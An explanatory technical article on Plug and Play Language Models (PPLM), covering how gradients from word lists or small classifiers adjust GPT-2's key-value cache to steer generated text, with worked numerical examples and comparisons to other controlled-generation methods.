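# Steering a language model with classifier gradients: PPLM and the methods that followed it

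## Controlling a language model without retraining it

A language model is a program that takes the opening of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. It continues the text by repeatedly drawing a word from these probabilities and adding it to the end. Controlled text generation means getting such a model to write with a chosen property, such as a political topic or a cheerful tone. The obvious way is to train the model further on text that has the property, but for a large model this takes a lot of computation and has to be repeated for each new property.

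The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), described by Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), steers a trained language model without changing the model itself. It adds a small separate scorer, the attribute model, which rates how far a text has the wanted property. Before drawing each word, PPLM shifts the language model's stored record of the text so far along the scorer's gradient (the direction of change that raises the score fastest). Most of the eight researchers worked at Uber AI, where Dathathri, from Caltech, and Madotto, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, were interns. Uber introduced the method to a wider public in a blog post, *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models*, on 5 December 2019. The experiments used the medium-sized version of OpenAI's GPT-2. The PPLM paper gives its size as 345 million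 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), although OpenAI had already listed the same model at 355 million in August 2019.

### From one token to the next

GPT-2 reads and writes tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, gave it a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. If a text x consists of the tokens x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on, its probability is a product of next-token probabilities:

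p(x) = p(x(0)) · p(x(1) | x(0)) · p(x(2) | x(0), x(1)) · …

A model that predicts the next token defines a probability for every possible text, which is the product of the probabilities it gives each token after the ones before it. Text is generated from left to right. At each step, the model computes a distribution for the next token, and a token is drawn from it and appended to the text.

GPT-2 is a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that transform them. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. The 345-million-parameter GPT-2 has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. After the last layer, a single matrix multiplication turns the latest token's hidden state into one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax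 function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Information passes between tokens in only one kind of step, self-attention, as Laus, Verdun and colleagues (2026) explain in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*. Each layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. To process token t, the layer compares that token's query q(t) with the key k(j) of every token up to and including t, converts the matches into weights a(j) that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

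attention output = a(0)·v(0) + a(1)·v(1) + … + a(t)·v(t), with a(j) proportional to exp(q(t)·k(j) / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key vector. A token's key determines how much weight the token gets, and its value determines what the token contributes.

### The cache

This sum uses only the newest query, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) states, but it uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens every time. Later tokens cannot change these keys and values, so implementations compute them once and store them in a key-value cache. According to *Beyond Speedup* (2026), the work for one new token grows with the square of the text's length without a cache, but only in proportion to the length with one.

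PPLM's notation treats the transformer as a machine that carries the cache forward. H(t) stands for the cache, meaning the pairs of keys and values from all layers for the text so far, and one step of generation reads:

o(t+1), H(t+1) = LM(x(t), H(t))

The model takes the current token x(t) and the cache, and returns an output vector o(t+1) and a cache one token longer. Multiplying o(t+1) by a matrix W and applying the softmax gives the next-token distribution, p(t+1) = Softmax(W·o(t+1)), from which the program samples x(t+1).

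H(t) holds everything the model carries over from the text before x(t). Changing H(t) therefore changes the model's later predictions without altering its weights or the text, and PPLM steers the model this way. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, describes the cache in ordinary use as "write-once per token and read-forever", whereas PPLM modifies it repeatedly. A change to a cached value passes linearly into the attention output, while a change to a key matters only to the extent that it lines up with the query. Laus and colleagues observe this for rounding errors caused by cache compression, and the same arithmetic applies to deliberate changes.

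The cache that PPLM changes is large. According to Singh's formula, PPLM's GPT-2 stores 2 × 24 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers per token, or about two and a half million for a passage of fifty tokens. Llama-3-70B, a much larger model from 2024, stores 163,840 numbers per token, and its cache for a text of 128,000 tokens fills 42 gigabytes.

### What the user wants, in symbols

A trained language model supplies p(x), the probability of a text in general. The user wants p(x|a), the probability of a text given that it has attribute a. Bayes' rule connects them. The probability that a text is x and has the attribute can be written in two ways, p(x|a)·p(a) and p(a|x)·p(x), and dividing both by p(a) gives

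p(x|a) = p(a|x)·p(x) / p(a)

The denominator is the same for every text, so p(x|a) ∝ p(a|x)·p(x). The attribute model, p(a|x), can be tiny because, as Uber put it, recognising positive text is easier than writing it.

Suppose that after "The food is awful" a language model gives one complaint a probability of 0.009 and one cheerful continuation a probability of 0.0001. The attribute model rates the complaint 1 percent likely to be positive and the cheerful continuation 90 percent. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.00009 in both cases, so the cheerful continuation, which was ninety times less likely, is now equally likely. It still has to be plausible English because the language model's probability, p(x), is part of the product.

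Scoring a text this way is easy, but generating one that scores well is harder. The simplest method, rejection sampling, generates texts with the unmodified model and discards those that the attribute model rejects, which takes 1/p(a) attempts on average. Uber's comparison of this to waiting for monkeys at typewriters to produce Shakespeare exaggerates the difficulty for a single broad attribute. Human annotators judged 4.4 percent of unmodified GPT-2's texts to be about the military and 3.7 percent of another set to be positive, which correspond to about 23 and 27 attempts. If those two attributes were independent, a user who wanted both would discard some 600 texts for each one kept. The prompt also matters, since few texts that begin with "The pizza" turn to religion without steering.

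### The options in 2019

One approach was to build the attribute into training from the start. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, put a control code such as Horror or Reviews in front of each training text, so that their model learned p(x|code) directly. With the code Horror, the prompt "A knife" led to a frightening scene with a spider; with Reviews, it led to a positive customer review of a kitchen knife. The control is good, but it required training a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text for about two weeks, using 256 cores of Google's specialised chips. The set of codes is also fixed. *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021) identifies this as the main drawback of the approach, since a new attribute requires a new labelled dataset and more training. When Dathathri and colleagues compared CTRL with PPLM, CTRL had no matching code for two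 of their seven topics, the military and space.

Reinforcement learning offered a way to start from an existing model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed people four continuations of a text at a time and asked which was best. About 5,000 such choices were enough for a style such as positive sentiment, while summarising took 60,000. They trained a reward model r to predict the choices, and then adjusted a GPT-2 of 774 million parameters over two million sample texts to maximise

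R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β·log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

where y is the continuation of prompt x, π is the model in training, ρ is the original and β sets the strength of the second term. That term charges the new model for drifting away from the old one. Without it, the model would find incoherent text that happens to please the reward model, a failure that PPLM also has to guard against. The outcome of all this labour is a separate copy of the model for each attribute.

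Weighted decoding needs no training of the language model at all. It changes the next-word probabilities directly. In the poetry generator of Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, each candidate word w gets the score

log p(w) + Σ weight(i) · f(i)(w)

plus the score of the words already written. Each feature f(i) measures something about the word, such as membership in a list or its sentiment. A word that the user asks for gets a bonus of 5, which multiplies its probability by about 148 before rescaling.

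Most attributes, however, do not depend on single words. In *What makes a good conversation?*, See and colleagues (2019) tried to make a chatbot ask more questions by favouring a list of question words, and at the extreme it replied "What???????". Penalising those words instead suppressed harmless sentences such as "I'm learning how to knit", because "how" was on the list. When they pushed for replies related to the other speaker's remark about coffee, a high weight produced a list of drinks. Dathathri and colleagues add that favouring listed words does nothing for related words outside the list, and a passage about science needs many of those. A classifier can replace the list by rating the text with each candidate word appended, but it then has to judge many candidates at every step.

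PPLM leaves the language model's weights unchanged, as weighted decoding does. It also aims to change the model's internal representations, as the two training methods do, rather than only adjusting word probabilities. The attribute model needs no training if it is a word list, while a classifier has roughly a thousand parameters to train per attribute.

### A method borrowed from images

PPLM takes its name and main idea from *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016), a paper on image generation published at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2017. Jason Yosinski co-wrote both that paper and the PPLM paper. The image system has a generator that can draw many kinds of picture and a separate condition network that determines what it draws. Users can replace the condition network with another. In an earlier version of the method, a generator trained on ImageNet,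 a standard photo collection, drew ballrooms and jail cells after the researchers attached a classifier of places, without retraining the generator.

The system starts from some image x and revises it repeatedly in the hope of reaching a sample from p(x|y) ∝ p(x)·p(y|x), where y is the wanted class:

new x = x + ε₁·∇log p(x) + ε₂·∇log p(y|x) + noise

The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to x. The first gradient makes the image more like images in general, the second makes the classifier more confident of the class, and the noise keeps the results varied. Setting ε₁ to zero removes the first gradient, and the procedure then tends to find "fooling" images, which the classifier labels with high confidence but a person cannot recognise. Similarly, Uber warned that optimising text for positivity alone can yield "great great great great great".

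A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but no token is a slightly more positive version of "potato". Dathathri and colleagues therefore apply the gradients to the cache, whose numbers vary continuously. PPLM adjusts the cache, writes one token and moves on, whereas the image system reworks the entire picture many times. Both methods derive from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which accepts or rejects each step to keep the samples true to the target distribution. The image system had already dropped that test, and PPLM does not restore it. Bayes' rule therefore gives the direction of PPLM's updates but does not guarantee that the finished texts follow p(x|a).

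### Four terms from the experiments

Top-k sampling restricts each draw to the k most probable tokens. A good model asked for the capital of Australia ranks Canberra first, so it always answers Canberra with k = 1 but occasionally answers Melbourne or Sydney with a larger k. PPLM's experiments used k = 10.

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a text has perplexity 40 if every token has probability 1/40. Researchers treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency, which is reasonable but risky. Keskar and colleagues note that always choosing the most probable word tends to produce loops of repeated phrases. Such loops can have very low perplexity. The PPLM paper measures perplexity with the original GPT, a different model from the one that wrote the text.

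Dist-n detects repetitive loops by dividing the number of distinct n-word sequences in a text by the total number of n-word sequences. "Great great great great great" has one distinct word out of five, so its Dist-1 is 0.2.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a steered next-word distribution p̃ and the original p, it is the sum over all words w of p̃(w)·log( p̃(w) / p(w) ), which is zero if steering changes nothing. If the original gives two words 50 percent each and steering shifts them to 90 and 10, the divergence is 0.37 with natural logarithms.

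## The update to cached keys and values, step by step

PPLM nudges the cache several times before it draws each token. Dathathri and colleagues write one nudge as

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

The perturbation ΔH has one entry for every number in the cache H. The gradient g has the same shape, and each of its entries is the rate at which log p(a | H + ΔH) changes as the matching entry of ΔH increases. The norm ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of g, computed separately for each transformer layer over its keys and values together. The step size α scales the update, and the exponent γ controls how the update's size depends on ‖g‖.

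### One token from start to finish

Suppose the prompt is "The potato" and the attribute is a list of science words. The code that Uber (2019) published puts a start-of-text marker in front of the prompt. If "potato" is a single token, the cache H holds the keys and values of the marker and of "The", while "potato" is the latest token x(t), which the model has yet to process. The program then goes through these stages:

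1. The unmodified model reads the whole text. The program keeps the resulting next-token distribution p as a reference.
2. The program sets ΔH to zero.
3. The latest token passes forward through all the layers. At each layer its query meets the keys and values in H + ΔH, and the pass ends in a next-token distribution.
4. The attribute model computes log p(a | H + ΔH). A word list needs only the distribution from stage 3, while a discriminator needs a further pass through the language model. The program also subtracts the KL penalty, which discourages departures from p.
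5. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in neural networks, works back from this score through the layers. In training it would supply a gradient for the weights. Here the code freezes the weights and collects the gradient for ΔH.
6. The program applies the update to ΔH and returns to stage 3, until it has made m updates. Dathathri and colleagues used m = 3 for word lists and m = 10 for discriminators.
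7. A last forward pass with H + ΔH gives the steered distribution p̃. The program blends p̃ with p (geometric mean fusion), keeps the ten most probable tokens and draws one.

In the notation of the previous section, the last pass is

õ(t+1), H(t+1) = LM(x(t), H(t) + ΔH(t)), with p̃(t+1) = Softmax(W·õ(t+1))

The program repeats stages 3 to 6 because a gradient is accurate only near the point where it was computed. After each small move, the best direction is slightly different.

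### A cache with two values

In this example, a one-layer model has two cached values, both (0, 1), and the latest token gives each an attention weight of 0.5. The vocabulary has three words, whose output vectors (the rows of W) are (1, 0) for "lab", (0, 1) for "pan" and (1, 1) for "the". The word list contains only "lab". The example leaves out the latest token's own key and value, the KL penalty and the fusion.

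The forward pass adds up the values in proportion to their weights:

output = 0.5·(0, 1) + 0.5·(0, 1) = (0, 1)

Each word's score is the dot product of this output with the word's vector. The score is 0 for "lab" and 1 for each of the other two words. The exponentials are 1, 2.718 and 2.718, with a sum of 6.437. "Lab" has a probability of 1/6.437 = 0.155, and the other two words have 0.422 each. The attribute score is log 0.155 = −1.862.

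The backward pass starts at the output. For a softmax, the gradient of log p(lab) is the vector of "lab" minus the average of all the word vectors, weighted by their probabilities:

(1, 0) − [0.155·(1, 0) + 0.422·(0, 1) + 0.422·(1, 1)] = (0.422, −0.845)

Only half of any change to a cached value reaches the output, so the gradient for each value is half the gradient for the output, or (0.211, −0.422). The gradient for the keys is zero because keys affect only the attention weights, and moving weight between two identical values does not change the output.

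The norm covers all four numbers in the two values:

‖g‖ = √(0.211² + 0.422² + 0.211² + 0.422²) = 0.668

With α = 1 and γ = 1, the update adds (0.211, −0.422)/0.668 = (0.316, −0.632) to each value. Both values move from (0, 1) to (0.316, 0.368). The new output is also (0.316, 0.368), since the weights still sum to one. The exponentials of the new scores are 1.372, 1.444 and 1.981, which sum to 4.797.

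| Word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lab | 0 | 0.155 | 0.316 | 0.286 |
| pan | 1 | 0.422 | 0.368 | 0.301 |
| the | 1 | 0.422 | 0.684 | 0.413 |

The attribute score rises from −1.862 to −1.252, a gain of 0.610. This is less than the gain predicted from the gradient, α‖g‖ = 0.668, because the gradient changes over the step.

The two unlisted words started with equal probabilities. "The" kept almost all of its probability because its vector shares a component with that of "lab", while "pan" lost more than a quarter. Weighted decoding would have kept the two equal, because it would have multiplied only the probability of "lab". In a real model, words on related subjects tend to have output vectors that point in similar directions, so an update that favours the listed words also favours related words outside the list.

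### Why PPLM changes only the cache

Later tokens read only the keys and values of earlier ones, so a change to any other vector would be lost after the current token unless it reached the cache. Changing the output vector o(t+1), for example, would affect only a single draw. The program therefore has to update and carry forward only the keys and values, as Uber's blog post points out. Dathathri and colleagues describe the effect as "gradual reinterpretations of the past". The word "potato" stays in the text, but later tokens retrieve something slightly different from it.

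Perturbations accumulate from token to token in Uber's code, even though the program sets ΔH back to zero for every new token. The forward pass in stage 7 returns a cache that contains H + ΔH, together with new keys and values for the latest token. The program uses this cache as H for the next token, so it adds each new ΔH to a cache that already includes all the earlier perturbations.

The perturbations also spread indirectly. In the first layer, the latest token's keys and values depend only on the token and its position, but in every higher layer they also depend on what the token retrieved from the perturbed cache in the layers below. The steering therefore partly affects these higher-layer cache entries even if PPLM has never modified them directly.

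In the two-value example, suppose the next token again gives each value half of its attention. The probability of "lab" starts at 0.286, and one more update of the same kind raises it to 0.461. The unmodified model would still give "lab" a probability of 0.155.

The code computes the reference distribution p by running the unmodified model over the whole text again at every token. The distribution therefore depends on the words that steering has produced, but not on the changes to the cache. The code can also stop steering after a chosen number of tokens by setting α to zero, which prevents new changes but leaves the old ones in the cache.

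### The length of a step

The distance that one update moves a layer's cache follows directly from the rule. The vector g has length ‖g‖, and the rule multiplies it by α/‖g‖^γ, so

step length = α · ‖g‖ / ‖g‖^γ = α‖g‖^(1−γ)

With γ = 0, this is ordinary gradient ascent, in which a gradient twice as strong gives a step twice as long. With γ = 1, the setting for discriminators, the step length is always α and the gradient determines only the direction, so m updates can move a layer by at most mα for each token. The drawback is that the step is just as long when the passage already has the desired attribute as when it doesn't.

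Each step changes any single number very little. At the 50th token, one layer of the GPT-2 model that PPLM used has about 50 × 2,048 = 102,400 cached numbers. A step of length 0.03, the sentiment setting, changes a typical one by about 0.0001. The step affects the text because every number moves in the direction that improves the score. A step of the same length in a random direction would typically change the score by only 1/320 as much, because 320 is the square root of 102,400.

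For word lists, Dathathri and colleagues set γ to 1.5, which makes the step length α/√‖g‖, so a weaker gradient produces a longer step. This is strange because, to a first approximation, a step raises the score by its length times ‖g‖, so steps are longest where each unit of change to the cache raises the score least.

The paper's remedy is to divide by the largest gradient norm so far in the passage instead of the current one. If M is that maximum for a given layer, the rule becomes

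step length = α‖g‖ / M^γ

For a given M, the length is again proportional to the gradient norm. In the table below, a layer's gradient norm is first 4 and later 0.25.

| Gradient norm | γ = 1, current norm | γ = 1.5, current norm | γ = 1.5, largest norm so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | α | 0.5α | 0.5α |
| 0.25 | α | 2α | 0.03α |

With the maximum M in the denominator, a gradient 16 times weaker produces a step 16 times shorter, whereas with the current norm the step would be four times longer. M can only grow until the code resets it at the start of a new passage, so one exceptionally strong gradient weakens steering in that layer for the rest of the passage. The code uses the maximum only when the attribute model consists of word lists alone. If the user combines a word list with a discriminator, the code uses the current norm and prints the warning "This is not optimized."

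Dathathri and colleagues explain the change by saying that a listed word should appear at least once in the passage, not at every token. They say that the maximum makes updates smaller where a listed word is less likely to appear, but the mathematics does not guarantee this. In the two-value example, the gradient norm falls from 0.668 to 0.548 after the first update, even though "lab" has become more likely. A weak gradient can mean that the listed words are already probable, or that the cache has little influence on them at this point in the sentence. A short step makes sense in both cases, so the change is reasonable even where their explanation does not hold.

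### Which tokens the update reaches

PPLM changes the keys and values of every token in the cache when it uses a discriminator, but only those of the five most recent tokens when it uses a word list. Dathathri and colleagues found that this five-token window gives more fluent passages. With the window, each token's entries go through five rounds of three updates, or 15 in total, and then stay fixed. Without it, the earliest entries keep changing until the text ends, which amounts to about 1,000 updates in a 100-token passage with m = 10.

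The code implements the window with a mask, an array of ones and zeros that multiplies the gradient. It computes the norm after applying the mask, so at γ = 1 a window would concentrate a step of the same length on fewer tokens. The paper also presents the window as a way to save computation, but the code computes the gradient for the whole cache before discarding most of it.

The mask in the published code does not match the paper's description. The mask is a block of ones followed by a block of zeros, and the cache stores the oldest token first, so once the cache is longer than five tokens, the mask selects the first five tokens instead of the last five. With "The issue focused on", one of the paper's prompts, it covers only the start-of-text marker and the four words of the prompt, and none of the text the model generated. This looks like a slip, because an optional setting makes the weights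 within the window rise from 0.2 for the oldest token to 1 for the newest, which suits a window that ends at the most recent token.

The difference matters because perturbations persist. A window that moves with the text updates each entry at most 15 times. A window fixed at the start updates the same five entries three more times with every token, so the perturbation of the prompt can keep growing. If the paper's experiments used a mask in this order, its finding about fluency concerns steering through the opening of the text.

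### Comparison with the Langevin sampler

The Langevin algorithm behind PPLM is one of a family of methods that sample from a distribution by taking many small random steps. The simplest of them, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, proposes a random move from the current point x to a new point x′. If x′ is more probable, the algorithm accepts the move. Otherwise, it accepts with probability p(x′)/p(x) and stays at x if the move is rejected. Over a long run, it visits each point in proportion to that point's probability.

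Random moves explore slowly, so the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm tilts its proposals uphill:

x′ = x + (σ²/2)·∇log p(x) + noise with variance σ²

The sampler then applies an acceptance test that corrects for the tilt. σ controls both the gradient step and the noise, and this balance keeps the sampler from just climbing to the nearest peak.

Nguyen and colleagues left this test out of their image system, arguing that the probability of acceptance approaches 1 as the steps shrink. They acknowledged that the system then samples from a slightly different distribution, but reported reasonable images even with moderate steps. They also set the sizes of the gradient step and the noise separately. Their best variant used a multiplier of 1 for the classifier's gradient and 10⁻¹⁷ for the noise. They kept some noise to make the sampling procedure a proper one, and observed that earlier methods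 without noise tended to converge on one image or a few, whatever the starting point.

PPLM goes further and adds no noise to the cache. Given the same text and settings, it computes the same perturbation every time, so all the variety comes from sampling the next token. This sampling protects PPLM from the worst of the collapse seen in images, since two passages diverge as soon as they draw different tokens. PPLM also differs from Langevin sampling in normalising the gradient. A Langevin step shrinks near a peak, where the gradient fades, whereas a PPLM step with γ = 1 does not. PPLM makes only 3 to 10 updates before choosing a token, while Nguyen and colleagues ran chains of 200 steps to test the variety of their images. Uber's blog post says that PPLM implements the Langevin sampler "approximately" and mentions "important differences".

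One could not simply add an acceptance test to the cache updates, because the test compares the probabilities of two states and the language model assigns probabilities only to texts. After an update, H + ΔH is generally not a cache that any text would have produced.

A test on finished texts is possible in principle. Because the perturbation involves no chance, the program can calculate the probability q(x) with which it writes a given text x. It could generate a second text x′ and replace x with it with probability

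min(1, [p(x′)·p(a|x′)·q(x)] / [p(x)·p(a|x)·q(x′)])

Repeating this many times would sample from p(x|a), but only among the texts that PPLM can generate, and top-k sampling rules out most possible texts. It would also require generating many complete texts for each one kept. The PPLM paper uses a cruder filter. It generates ten texts, discards the repetitive ones and keeps those that the attribute model scores highest.

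The main drawback of having no test is that the settings determine the result. In the full Langevin algorithm, the step size affects how soon the samples become representative, but not the distribution they represent. In PPLM, the distribution itself depends on α, γ and m. In the two-value example, "lab" has a probability of 0.286 after one update and 0.461 after two. Neither number follows from Bayes' rule, which gives "lab" a probability of 1 if the attribute is that the next word comes from the list.

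For word lists, at least, exact sampling would be useless for writing, since every word of the text would come from the list. A partial push is better, but users can't work out from the theory how hard to push and have to find out by trial.

*PPLM Revisited* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) tried to reproduce the method by running the original notebook with the prompt "The potato" and the military word list. With the settings unchanged, one of three texts contained a military word, and that text seemed closer to cooking than to war. With the settings tuned according to the original instructions, all the texts contained military words, but none had a real connection to potatoes.

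Three texts per setting are thin evidence, but the researchers also tried 400 random combinations of settings on 31 pairs of prompts and word lists. They generated five short texts for each combination and pair, 62,000 in all. The settings that lowered perplexity tended to increase repetition. ICLR Blog Track concludes that steering towards a topic is feasible but needs careful tuning, and that even good settings do not guarantee a text in which prompt and topic fit together. The missing acceptance test is probably not the only reason for a poor fit, because GPT-2 can write little that connects potatoes with the military under any sampling method.

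## The attribute models that supply the gradient

PPLM's update works with any score log p(a|x) that can be differentiated with respect to the cache. Dathathri and colleagues used word lists to score topics and small trained classifiers, called discriminators, to score sentiment and toxicity.

### The word-list score and its gradient

For a word list B, the score is the logarithm of the total probability that the language model gives to the listed words as next token:

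log p(a|x) = log P, with P = Σ p(t+1)[w] over the words w in B

The word lists came from Enchanted Learning, an educational website. The space list has 18 words, including "planet", "orbit" and "star", while the science list has 48 and the military list well over a hundred. The score covers a single token, so Uber's code drops, without warning, any word that GPT-2 splits into several tokens. The score also doesn't reflect a word's meaning. When steered towards space from the prompt "The pizza", GPT-2 described a restaurant with "an outdoor space space".

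The gradient has a simple form at the logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. A small increase in the logit z(j) of word j changes p(j) at the rate p(j)·(1 − p(j)) and every other p(w) at the rate −p(w)·p(j). Adding up these rates over the list gives

∂P/∂z(j) = p(j) − P·p(j) if j is on the list, and −P·p(j) if it is not

Dividing by P gives the derivative of log P:

∂ log P / ∂z(j) = q(j) − p(j)

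Here q is the model's next-word distribution restricted to the list and rescaled to sum to one, so q(j) is p(j)/P for a listed word and zero for any other.

Suppose the model has only five candidate words, three of them are on the science list, and P = 0.1. The last column shows the probabilities after adding q − p to the logits once.

| Next word | Listed | p | q | q − p | p after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
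| research | yes | 0.080 | 0.80 | +0.720 | 0.217 |
| energy | yes | 0.015 | 0.15 | +0.135 | 0.023 |
| telescope | yes | 0.005 | 0.05 | +0.045 | 0.007 |
| garden | no | 0.400 | 0 | −0.400 | 0.354 |
| the | no | 0.500 | 0 | −0.500 | 0.400 |

"Research" gets 80 percent of the upward push because it started with 80 percent of the list's probability. The step raises it from 16 times as likely as "telescope" to 31 times as likely.

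This happens because the score is the logarithm of a sum. With a sum of logarithms, Σ log p(w), the gradient for a listed word would be 1 − 3p(j), where 3 is the number of listed words. "Telescope" would then get a push of 0.985 and "research" only 0.76, even in a sentence where a telescope makes no sense. With the logarithm of the sum, the listed word that is most likely in context gets the largest push. A drawback is that this encourages repetition, because GPT-2 often assigns a high probability to a word it has just used, and the gradient then pushes that word hardest.

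The upward pushes add up to 1 − P, or 0.9 in the example. If the listed words had a total probability of 0.0001, the pushes would add up to 0.9999. An improbable list therefore does not weaken the gradient at the logits, although the gradient may be weak by the time it reaches the cache.

### Why related words rise as well

In the two-value example of the previous section, an update towards "lab" also favoured an unlisted word with a similar vector. For a list of several words, backpropagation turns q − p into this direction for the output vector o:

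Wᵀ(q − p) = average vector of the listed words − average vector of all words

The first average uses the weights q and the second uses p. A small move in this direction makes a word more likely if its vector differs from the overall average in roughly the same way as the listed words' vectors do.

In the next example, only "laws" is on the list. The output vector starts at (0, 0), so each of the three words has a probability of one third. The average of their vectors is (0.267, 0.2), and the direction is (1, 0) − (0.267, 0.2) = (0.733, −0.2). The fourth column shows the result of moving the output vector by that amount. The last column shows weighted decoding with the strength used in the PPLM paper. This method multiplies the probability of each listed word by 11 and then rescales the probabilities.

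| Word | Vector | Before | Output vector moved | Listed word reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| laws | (1, 0) | 0.333 | 0.501 | 0.846 |
| philosophers | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.333 | 0.384 | 0.077 |
| potatoes | (−1, 0) | 0.333 | 0.116 | 0.077 |

"Philosophers" gains from the move, whereas reweighting makes it less likely, by the same factor as "potatoes".

The words in this example come from one of the paper's samples. GPT-2 was given the prompt "The issue focused" and steered towards science. It first generated text about a question that had puzzled many philosophers, and only later produced its first listed word, "laws". Uber's blog post attributes this to a coherent shift of the whole topic. The arithmetic supports that explanation, but a single sample is weak evidence because GPT-2 could have generated the same opening without steering.

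Weighted decoding can still indirectly make related words more likely, because once it has put "laws" into the text, the unmodified language model gives them a higher probability. PPLM can raise their probability before any listed word has appeared.

### A classifier on the model's own states

Sentiment is harder to capture with a list, since a review can be scathing without containing a single rude word. For such attributes, Dathathri and colleagues trained a discriminator on labelled examples. It takes the hidden states that GPT-2 produces at its last layer, one per token, and averages them into a single vector h̄ of 1,024 numbers. A linear layer then computes a score for each class c, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

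score(c) = u(c)·h̄ + b(c), with f(c) = exp(score(c)) / Σ exp(score(c′))

Each class has 1,024 weights u(c) and one constant b(c), which makes 1,025 parameters. The sentiment classifier has five classes, so it has 5,125 parameters, about 67,000 times fewer than GPT-2 (the paper's abstract rounds this up to 100,000). A second classifier, for clickbait headlines, has two classes.

The average of the hidden states retains some information about word order, because each state depends on the tokens before it. For example, "good" has a different state after "not" than after "very".

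The gradient of log f(a) with respect to h̄ has the same form as the word-list gradient:

u(a) − Σ f(c)·u(c)

It is the weight vector of the wanted class minus the average of all the class vectors, weighted by their current probabilities.

The sentiment model was trained on SST-5, the five-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which consists of sentences from film reviews. According to a Stanford course handout, the training set has 1,092 very negative sentences, 2,218 negative and 1,624 neutral, and the rest are positive or very positive. PPLM steers towards one of the two extreme classes. Stanford numbers the classes from 0 for very negative to 4 for very positive, but Uber's code uses 2 for very positive and 3 for very negative. If a user enters 4, the program prints a notice and steers towards very negative text.

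### The token that does not exist yet

Unlike a word list, a discriminator needs the next token's hidden state, which does not exist until the program has chosen the token. In the paper's notation, the objective is

log p(a|x) = log f(o(:t+1), o(t+2))

where o(:t+1) stands for the states of the text so far and o(t+2) for the state that the model computes after reading the new token x(t+1).

Choosing a token blocks the gradient. A tiny change to the cache nearly always leaves the chosen token, and so the score, unchanged. Occasionally it changes the token, and the score jumps. The derivative is therefore zero except at the jumps, where it does not exist.

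Using the current token's state would be easier, since it changes smoothly with the cache. Uber's code includes this state in the average but treats it as a constant during backpropagation. Otherwise, an update could raise the score by altering the state that the classifier reads, with little effect on the words. The code also computes the new token's state from the unmodified cache. A perturbation can therefore improve the score only by changing the next-word probabilities.

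Dathathri and colleagues wanted to shift the whole distribution so that the next token would, on average, score better. They rejected the cruder solution of picking the highest-scoring token because it limits the variety of the text and can make it degenerate. Computing the average score exactly would take a separate pass through the model for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary.

They considered two standard ways of estimating the gradient. REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, draws sample tokens, scores each one and averages

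score(w) · ∇ log p̃(w)

over the samples. The estimate is correct on average, but it varies widely unless the program draws many tokens. The Gumbel-Softmax trick adds random noise to the logits and replaces the hard choice with a steep softmax. The result is a blend of tokens, usually dominated by one of them, through which a gradient can pass. The paper says that both would slow convergence but reports no comparison. The concern is plausible, since PPLM makes only ten updates per token with a discriminator and has little opportunity to average out noise.

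PPLM instead feeds the whole distribution forward. A language model starts processing a token by looking up its embedding, a vector E(w) that stands for the word. The code computes the average of all the embeddings, weighted by the steered probabilities,

ē = Σ p̃(w)·E(w)

and passes ē through the model as if it were a token. If "delicious" has a probability of 60 percent and "awful" 40 percent, the model reads a 60:40 blend of the two. The blend changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the gradient can flow from the classifier to the cache. It also takes only one extra pass.

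### Bias and short sight

The average embedding is exact, but the model's layers and the classifier are nonlinear, so the score of the average embedding generally differs from the average of the words' scores. Suppose the embeddings of "delicious" and "disgusting" are +1 and −1, and the classifier gives an embedding e the probability 1/(1 + exp(−3e)) of being positive. "Delicious" then has a probability of 95.3 percent and a log score of −0.05, while "disgusting" has 4.7 percent and −3.05. If the two words are equally likely, the true average score is −1.55. The average embedding is 0, which has a probability of 50 percent and a log score of −0.69.

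The gradient can also be wrong. In this example, the true average score always rises by 3 per unit of probability moved from "disgusting" to "delicious". The blend's score rises at the same rate when the two words are equally likely, but at a rate of 0.5 when "delicious" has a probability of 90 percent and 5.5 when it has a probability of 10 percent.

An error in the size of the gradient has little effect here, because discriminator updates depend only on the gradient's direction. Errors that differ between words do more harm because they change that direction. The blend also includes thousands of improbable tokens that top-k sampling will never draw, and the classifier was not trained on blends.

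Even a perfect estimate would look only one token ahead. After "The food is", the word "not" seems a poor start for a positive review, although the sentence might continue "not only cheap but delicious". Dathathri and colleagues call their approach greedy. Uber's code can be set to look further ahead, but the default is one token. Each additional step makes a new blend from the distribution that the model computed from the previous one, so errors can accumulate.

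Because h̄ is an average over the text, the new token makes up only 2 percent of it in a text of 50 tokens, and this share shrinks as the text grows. Rescaling compensates for the weaker gradient, but updates of the same size then raise the score by less and less.

### Several attributes at once

To combine attributes, PPLM adds their log scores:

log p(a₁|x) + log p(a₂|x) + …

The sum of the attributes' log-probabilities equals the log of the probability that the text has all of them, if the attributes are independent given the text. The sum can include both word lists and a discriminator.

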